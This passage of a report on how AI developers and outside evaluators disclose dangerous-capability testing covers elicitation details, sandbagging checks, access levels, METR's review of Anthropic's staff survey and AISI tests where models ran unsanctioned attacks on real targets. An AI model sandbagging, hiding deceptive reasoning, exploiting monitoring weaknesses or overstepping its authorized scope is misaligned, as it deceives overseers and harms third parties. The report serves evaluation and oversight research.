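No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a full account of elicitation, an example question, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong. Anthropic's report, for instance, covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether a model needed to recall facts or plan several steps. They therefore couldn't judge whether a short prompt without tools was a fair test.

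The three researchers all helped design STREAM, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Their sample is also small and old. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so the numbers are better evidence of what companies tend to leave out than of how good any company's reports are now.

### Two versions of o3's virology test

A single line about answer format can change how readers interpret a test result. On one virology test, o3 and o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer. When they had to give every correct answer without being told how many there were, as SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

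Guessing explains part of the difference in difficulty. If a question has five options, a model that picks one at random has a 20% chance of being right. If any combination of options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers (2⁵ − 1), and a random guess has about a 3% chance. A model can also get a single-answer question right by eliminating the obviously wrong options, but this helps much less when it has to judge every option separately.

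Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score models could get on the easier version. If so, that version could no longer distinguish between them. They note that OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not account for the whole drop from 59% to 44%. The comparison between o3 and o1 is sounder, because both models took the same test each time.

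OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But the report didn't explain how the format might affect the result. OpenAI could have added a sentence saying that the single-answer version was easier and might not separate strong models, so that readers wouldn't conclude that o3 had made no progress. It did explain this kind of effect for the changes it made to its laboratory protocols test.

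### What evaluators need to know

A company may know things about its model that don't appear in any test result. METR's template for a safety framework lists questions that a developer should answer for its evaluation teams. Under the template, several of the developer's researchers check the answers for important omissions before the teams receive them. METR based the list partly on what it learned from OpenAI while evaluating GPT-5. The template doesn't divide the answers into public and private ones, so the division below is only a suggestion.

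| What evaluators should learn | What the public report could include | What the company could keep for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff spent at least one full-time week on elicitation for complex agent tasks | The time spent and the types of task | Training data and methods |
| Whether an outsider with a simple scaffold would match the company's best results | The size of any gap | The company's better scaffold |
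| Whether undisclosed tools or techniques would substantially change a dangerous capability | Whether there are any and roughly how much they raise the score | How they work |
| Whether training quietly reduced a dangerous capability | Which tests this may have affected | Details that would help someone restore the capability |
| Whether staff saw signs of sandbagging, including in early versions | What they saw, how often and in which version | Full transcripts |

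The outsider in this question is someone who has worked with language models but doesn't know this one. If the company scores 70% on a hacking test and expects such a person to score 45%, then a 45% from an outside evaluator is weak evidence about the model's limits. Readers need to know about this gap even if the company doesn't explain how its scaffold works.

The question about training covers a problem that a refusal count would miss. Suppose a company trains its model to give vague or mistaken answers about dangerous viruses. The model might answer every question in a test and still score low, and the company could truthfully report that it never refused. But someone who stole the weights might be able to undo the training, and the score would then understate what the stolen model could do.

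METR also asks whether a company repeatedly adjusted its model to do well on the same tests it uses to measure risk, in which case the scores may be too high rather than too low. It also wants to know whether anyone has summarised or altered the model's written reasoning, and whether training penalised reasoning that mentioned deception. If it did, the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out, so evaluators should be less reassured if they find no signs of sandbagging in what it writes.

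The public needs at least the short answers to these questions. Most are yes or no, and they can change the meaning of every score in the report. The case for publishing full transcripts and unreleased techniques is weaker, because they could help attackers or competitors and would tell most readers little more.

### Guidance beyond biology and chemistry

McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They also offer preliminary advice on studies with human participants, which their criteria don't fully cover. Broader guides followed in 2026. The AAIMES Network (2026), an international group of government AI institutes, published advice on automatically scored tests in any field. Its advice treats elicitation experiments as part of test design, so evaluators should do them before the main run.

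OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that a report describe the tasks, the system, the elicitation methods, the budget (including the cost of each success, where possible) and any checks for cheating, leaked questions and sandbagging. OpenAI wrote the guide for outside evaluators, but developers could use the same list for their own tests.

A report should also state whether the test was meant to compare two models, find the most that one model can do, or measure how well a model's safeguards resist a realistic attacker. If a company uses scores from a comparison to show that a model is below a tier, readers should ask whether the model would have scored higher under conditions chosen to suit it, rather than the ones shared by both models.

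In OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better with a scaffold that used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. Evaluators who left out compaction would have underestimated the model, even with the right prompt and plenty of tokens. In a hacking test by AISI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. OpenAI and AISI both think reports should call such scores lower bounds.

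Checks can also lower an estimate. METR first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after human reviewers rejected successes that came from cheating.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. That is a reasonable starting point, since many users will work with the model that way. But an attacker can use another company's scaffold or build one, so a Codex result alone wouldn't show the most a model could do.

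OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 contain useful details of this kind. The table is an informal reading of particular results and doesn't grade either report as a whole.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals or safeguards | Biology scores before and after counting refusals as correct | Judgement about weapons help made for the model without safeguards |
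| Effort | 29 hours for a browser attack; up to 64 helper agents at once in the expert-led tests | 16 hours for each pair of people in a plant biology exercise |
| Meaning of a score | Indicative thresholds for four biology tests | A score of 0.80 considered notable on a virus-planning task |
| Known weakness | Some flaws in a hacking test may have been in the training data | Shorter answers lost marks for skipped steps |

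The two columns describe different kinds of test, so they don't show which company reports better. Judging that would require grading every test in both reports, including the number of runs and the token limits.

### A poor disclosure and a full one

Suppose a company tests its model on virology questions. It has decided in advance that a score below 40% will rule out expert ability. Its report contains this sentence:

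> After extensive elicitation, the model scored 31% on our virology test, below our rule-out threshold of 40%.

The sentence could be true whether the company spent an afternoon on the test or two months. A full disclosure might read:

> We tested the 3 March version of the model, which we had trained not to refuse. The version we released on 24 March had two more weeks of training and scored one point higher on a general science test. The virology test has 100 short-answer questions. The model could search the web, run code and use up to 200,000 tokens per attempt. Three people spent four weeks trying 12 prompts on separate practice questions. We allowed five attempts at each test question. The model was right on 31% of attempts (95% interval across questions: 23% to 39%) and at least once on 46% of questions. It still refused on 4% of attempts, which we counted as wrong. On 20 of the questions,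 we also raised the token limit tenfold, and the score rose from 30% to 37%. We did not fine-tune the model on similar questions. The test does not require the model to interpret photographs.

The full version is fairly short, and it makes the company's conclusion much harder to accept. If the model had correctly answered every question it refused, it would have scored 35%. If using ten times as many tokens also added seven points on the whole test, as it did on 20 questions, the score would then reach 42%, above the threshold.

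That is probably too high, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. Twenty questions are also too few for a precise estimate, and the 46% figure matters only if a user could tell which of five answers was right. But the company can no longer claim that the test rules out expert ability. It should report the result as inconclusive, then test the model with a larger budget on all 100 questions.

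Readers can also see what results to ask for next, which they couldn't tell from the first sentence. The most useful missing result is probably the score after fine-tuning, since someone with access to the weights could fine-tune the model.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Companies often write model reports in a hurry before a commercial release, so McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the extra work and provided a three-page template. A company can describe its standard methods once for all its tests, and it can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. Testers should already have most of the information, because they had to choose a model version and a token limit to run the test.

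Extra experiments take more money and time. Ten times as many tokens might cost ten times as much, and an expert panel can take weeks to recruit. STREAM doesn't require a company to do this work. The company can explain that it didn't and let readers decide how much the omission matters. ISED thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's possible impact and risk, so a small model far from any risk tier could have a much shorter account.

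Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold a scaffold than to withhold the test conditions. A competitor could copy a clever scaffold but would gain little from learning that a model had five attempts and 200,000 tokens. Similarly, preventing misuse is a better reason to withhold a list of successful jailbreaks, which would directly help attackers, than to withhold the number of hours testers spent on jailbreaking.

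ISED therefore recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developers. For elicitation, the public version could contain everything in the virology company's longer passage. A government institute could also receive the prompts, the scaffold, the fine-tuning data and the dangerous questions. If an outside tester found a way around the safeguards, the developer would need the full method to fix it.

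Test questions also need protection so that later models don't learn the answers in training. ISED suggests keeping a large share of them private and publishing information about how the evaluators made and checked them. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single example is much less risky.

A company could use a tiered system to keep anything embarrassing in the private version. To make this harder, the public report should list what the company withheld and why, and name the independent body that saw it.

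## How outside evaluators' findings should be shown

Many model reports mention outside experts. Readers can't tell from a sentence such as "independent experts evaluated the model before release" whether the experts tested the model, read the company's evidence or examined how the company makes its decisions. Each kind of work supports a different conclusion.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

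Suppose a company reports that its model solved 31 of 100 hacking challenges. An outside team runs the model on the same challenges with a better scaffold, and the model solves 44. A reviewer reads the company's logs and notices that a software fault made 16 of the challenges impossible, so the model solved 31 of the 84 that were possible, or 37%. An auditor who can see internal records learns that staff ran the test three times and reported the lowest score.

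Testing gives the most direct evidence of what a model can do. If outsiders get a higher score than the company did, readers know that the company missed something. If they don't, readers learn less, because the outsiders may have had less time, weaker tools or a version of the model with its safeguards on.

A review can show whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways to do this, such as repeating the company's most important tests, judging whether a test measures the right ability, or following the whole argument from the results to the release decision. Reviewers who only read documents learn how the company meant its tests and safeguards to work, but they may miss faults that appear only when someone runs them.

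In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to look beyond any single model to the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

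Outside experts also help companies design and run internal tests. The Frontier Model Forum counts this help as third-party assessment too, and it can greatly improve a test that needs specialist knowledge. But it doesn't give readers an independent check, so a report shouldn't present it as one.

The forum generally holds that outside assessments complement a company's own safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. As an industry body, it has an interest in keeping companies' own assessments central. Its argument is still sound, since an outside team with a few weeks can't repeat months of internal testing. But the argument doesn't justify omitting an outside team's findings from the report when they contradict the company's.

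### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires companies to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

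Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The Code defines independence as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. It's unclear how this applies to fees. A large testing firm that does one paid job for a developer probably isn't dependent on it, but a small one that gets most of its income from that developer probably is.

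Outside evaluators should get the same kind of model access, computing power, information and time that Appendix 3.4 gives a company's own teams, including at least 20 business days in most cases. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their express permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train its next model to answer them.

Measure 7.4 requires the company's Model Report to include or link to any available reports from the external evaluators and from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it. The company must also explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, which exception applied.

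This is a good rule because it lets the AI Office read the evaluators' own words. A company that only summarised an outside report could keep the reassuring sentence and drop the warning next to it. The rule that inclusion isn't endorsement also helps, since a company can attach a critical report and explain separately why it disagrees.

The rule has gaps, though. Strict confidentiality terms in a contract could leave very little to attach. The measure covers evaluators who test the model and outsiders who review its security, so it may not cover someone who only reviews the company's reasoning. Since the Model Report goes to the AI Office, the public may not see any of this material.

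### How much access the evaluators had

Companies have often given outside evaluators much less time than the 20 business days the Code suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it will struggle to build new ones or find out why a run failed.

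Besides time, Charnock and colleagues look at what evaluators can do with the model and what the company tells them about it, and they combine these into three levels of access. They link each level to a term the Code uses in defining "appropriate" measures.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
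| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine the model's internal activity fully and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

An access level is a useful label, but readers also need details such as which version of the model was tested. Black-box testers could get very different scores from a helpful-only version than from one that refuses most dangerous questions. AL1 access can also be too low for some purposes, such as checking for sandbagging. In the sandbagging experiments, fine-tuning on correct examples was the most reliable way to recover a hidden ability, and the taxonomy puts fine-tuning at the white-box level. An evaluator with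 AL1 access who found no sandbagging therefore couldn't have used the best available check.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the company. Outsiders who can fine-tune a model or study its safety classifiers learn things that would help an attacker, and they might accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators use a controlled interface instead of giving them the weights, by giving them temporary accounts, or by having them read documents on site. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and would give evaluators only the minimum information they need. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a company and an evaluator can still easily disagree about what the evaluator needs, because it's hard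 to know in advance which information will matter.

### What to disclose about an outside evaluation

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The summary can be a separate document or part of a model report.

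They also checked 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside bodies, for this information. Only seven specified the evaluators' access, computing power or time. Three described how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None said what would make its findings out of date.

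Outside evaluators did no better on this point. All six METR and AISI reports in the sample scored zero for information on selection and payment. The results suggest that evaluators, like companies, tend to describe the tests in more detail than the relationship between evaluator and company. But Staufer and colleagues used a simple three-point scale, and their sample is now too old to show how evaluators report today.

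Rules gave them little reason to do otherwise. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the same study, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the evaluation process, and two called for disclosure about evaluators' access and resources.

Readers need to know which model version the evaluator tested, for the same reason as with a company's own tests. The company's rights over what the evaluator publishes matter just as much. A right to correct factual errors or remove dangerous details is reasonable, but a right to block publication is much more serious, because readers then can't tell whether evaluators also wrote unfavourable reports.

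A short entry can cover most of this. For the invented hacking test, the company might write:

> Evaluator A tested the 3 March version of the model for 12 working days. Its testers could read the model's full reasoning but did not have a version trained not to refuse. We paid Evaluator A a fixed fee, which did not depend on the result and made up about 4% of its income last year. We could correct factual errors and remove dangerous details in its report, but could not block publication. The model solved 44 of 100 challenges in Evaluator A's tests and 31 in ours. We think Evaluator A's scaffold explains the difference, and we used the higher score to choose the tier. Evaluator A's full report is linked here.

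Readers can tell from this entry that even 44 may be too low, because Evaluator A had only 12 days and some of the failures may have been refusals. Readers can also see that the company and the evaluator disagreed, and what the company did about it. OpenAI's report on Astra, by contrast, put Irregular's mixed results next to the company's own stronger ones without explaining why they differed.

### METR and Anthropic's staff survey

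METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much a short summary of an outside review can leave out. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

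Fifteen of the 16 participants thought Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, and one had not given a clear answer. Anthropic's Risk Report, however, said that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five participants had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest one, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

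The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 15 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have written that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher tier in or out, and the key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it saw only summaries.

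A further objection was that Anthropic showed only that the model couldn't fully automate research, which didn't rule out an enormous speedup in AI progress. Even if a model can't replace researchers, it might speed up progress that much by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reasons came from outside the Risk Report: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report.

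The summary "METR agreed with our assessment" would therefore be true but misleading. METR makes this mistake less likely by rating each major claim separately for the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement. It agreed with the claim that the risk was very low but found significant problems with the reasoning. It was uncertain about the narrower claim that Opus 4.6's limits were enough to consider the risk low. A company could fit a table of such ratings into a few lines of its model report.

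METR published two versions of the review. In the original, it criticised the miscounted answer. In the updated version, it assumed Anthropic would correct the error, and so found no problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Anyone who saw only the updated version could have missed the error, and METR recommends the original. When a company corrects its report after a review, it should say what it changed, as the EU Code requires for updated Model Reports.

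METR also disclosed the terms of its work. It received the first confidential documents on 6 March and sent Anthropic both versions on 27 April. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact sensitive information, though it redacted nothing. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions. That would be an improvement, because an evaluator that knows its client can block a report may write a milder one without being asked.

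### AISI and OpenAI on the same models

OpenAI wrote in the opening summary of the Astra system card that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The news site The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

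Both statements can be accurate. OpenAI based its comparison on its own tests, including the replayed coding tasks. AISI tested the models in simulated attacks, which gave them different opportunities to misbehave. The instructions also matter, since Astra misbehaved far less when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. But OpenAI's sentence makes a general claim about the model. "Stronger in our tests" would have been safer, and OpenAI could update the card to link to AISI's result.

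OpenAI's summary mentions "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". Someone who read only the opening pages would know that the model recognising tests was a complication, but not that Apollo thought this undermined the favourable result of its tests.

The two organisations also published separate accounts of an incident in AISI's testing on 28 July 2026, when AI agents in a hacking exercise acted against real targets on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counted 19 events, attributing two to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to models "from another lab".

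OpenAI kept the facts a reader most needs to judge its model's behaviour. AISI had given the agents live internet access, switched off the model's cyber classifiers and named several systems as out of bounds. The counts are harder to compare because "two of 19" is in events and "10 of 122" is in runs, and a single run can contain several events. Neither figure gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour, because a reader would also need to know how many of the 122 runs used the model.

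The incident was also a failure of the evaluator's precautions. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without isolating them from the network, and he quoted AISI's explanation that internet access was a deliberate part of the test. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. A report that relies on an outside test of dangerous abilities should describe how the evaluator contained the model, because an accident can harm other people and because companies will be reluctant to share their least restricted models with evaluators who can't contain them.

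### Attestations for what a company can't publish

When evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a test about making a pathogen, a company can instead publish an attestation from an independent party that has read it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a very short statement about omissions. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, METR left out no information from any of the four companies that was important to its conclusions. This tells readers that the public version gives METR's main reasons, though not what METR left out.

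A reviewer can make this kind of statement only if it knows what the public version omits. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR again worked from an unredacted report for Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what Anthropic removed for the public version. A reviewer that saw only the redacted text could judge the published argument but not whether the missing passages would change it.

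An attestation should name the people or organisation responsible and describe the type of material they saw. It should state the question they answered, because confirming that the redactions protect the public is different from confirming that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. It should also say whether they could ask for more documents and whether they had any reservations. For the pathogen test, a useful attestation might read: "Two virologists on our staff read all 80 questions and 40 of the model's answers, which we chose at random. We agree with the company's scoring on 37 of the 40. We did not run the model ourselves."

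Readers can tell from that last sentence that the virologists confirmed the scoring but not the elicitation. The three disagreements also matter, because if the company wrongly marked all three answers as failures, the model's true score would be higher, perhaps by about 7.5 percentage points (3 out of 40). Readers would learn none of this from an attestation that said only "we reviewed the evidence and found it satisfactory".

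### Embedded evaluators and audits

Most outside evaluators see a model only briefly, but an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems. METR (2026), a progress report from June, describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An outsider with only a normal user's access could not have done this. The researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring, though METR thought current models would find them very hard to exploit.

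In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

An outside team that works in the company's offices for a year but reports only to its management may make the model safer without giving the public any new evidence. A model report should therefore state what the team could see, whom it reports to, whether it disagreed with the model's risk tier, and whether it can publish its findings and, if so, whether it needs permission.

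Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What readers could rely on | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that leans heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader look at risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
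| AAL-3 | An audit that takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

If the best current assessments only reach AAL-1, readers should not take "independently audited" in a model report to mean that the auditor could have caught deliberate deception by the company. The report should give the level or describe plainly what the auditor had to take on trust.

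Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A company that retrains its model in May shouldn't keep citing an April audit without checking them. Stating the conditions would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in all 20 reports they reviewed.

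Money threatens auditors' independence. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company can shop around for one that is. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement and a waiting period before people move between audit jobs and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo, and could benefit from more demand for audits. Their case for more auditing therefore deserves close scrutiny, though the conflict rules they propose would also constrain their own organisations.

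Companies can also limit scrutiny by deciding when it happens. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not. Reviews can also be partial, as when METR's review of the February Risk Report covered the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. A report should list the parts that no outsider has checked.

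There may not be enough qualified people to do these evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. For a rough estimate of what the EU Code might demand, suppose ten companies each release four models a year, and each model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the Code's four specified risks. At 20 business days each, those 160 evaluations would take 3,200 working days, or a full year's work for about 14 teams if each team works 230 days a year.

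Fourteen teams is an achievable number, but they couldn't spread the work evenly, because companies often release models close together and want results just before each release. A team that can test for biological risks can't simply switch to testing for hacking risks. Some models will qualify for the Code's exemption, which would reduce the work, but reviews, attestations and audits would add to it. If evaluators remain scarce, companies may use the Code's second exception more often. Their reports would then need to show how hard they looked for an evaluator and how much they widened the safety margin because they didn't find one.
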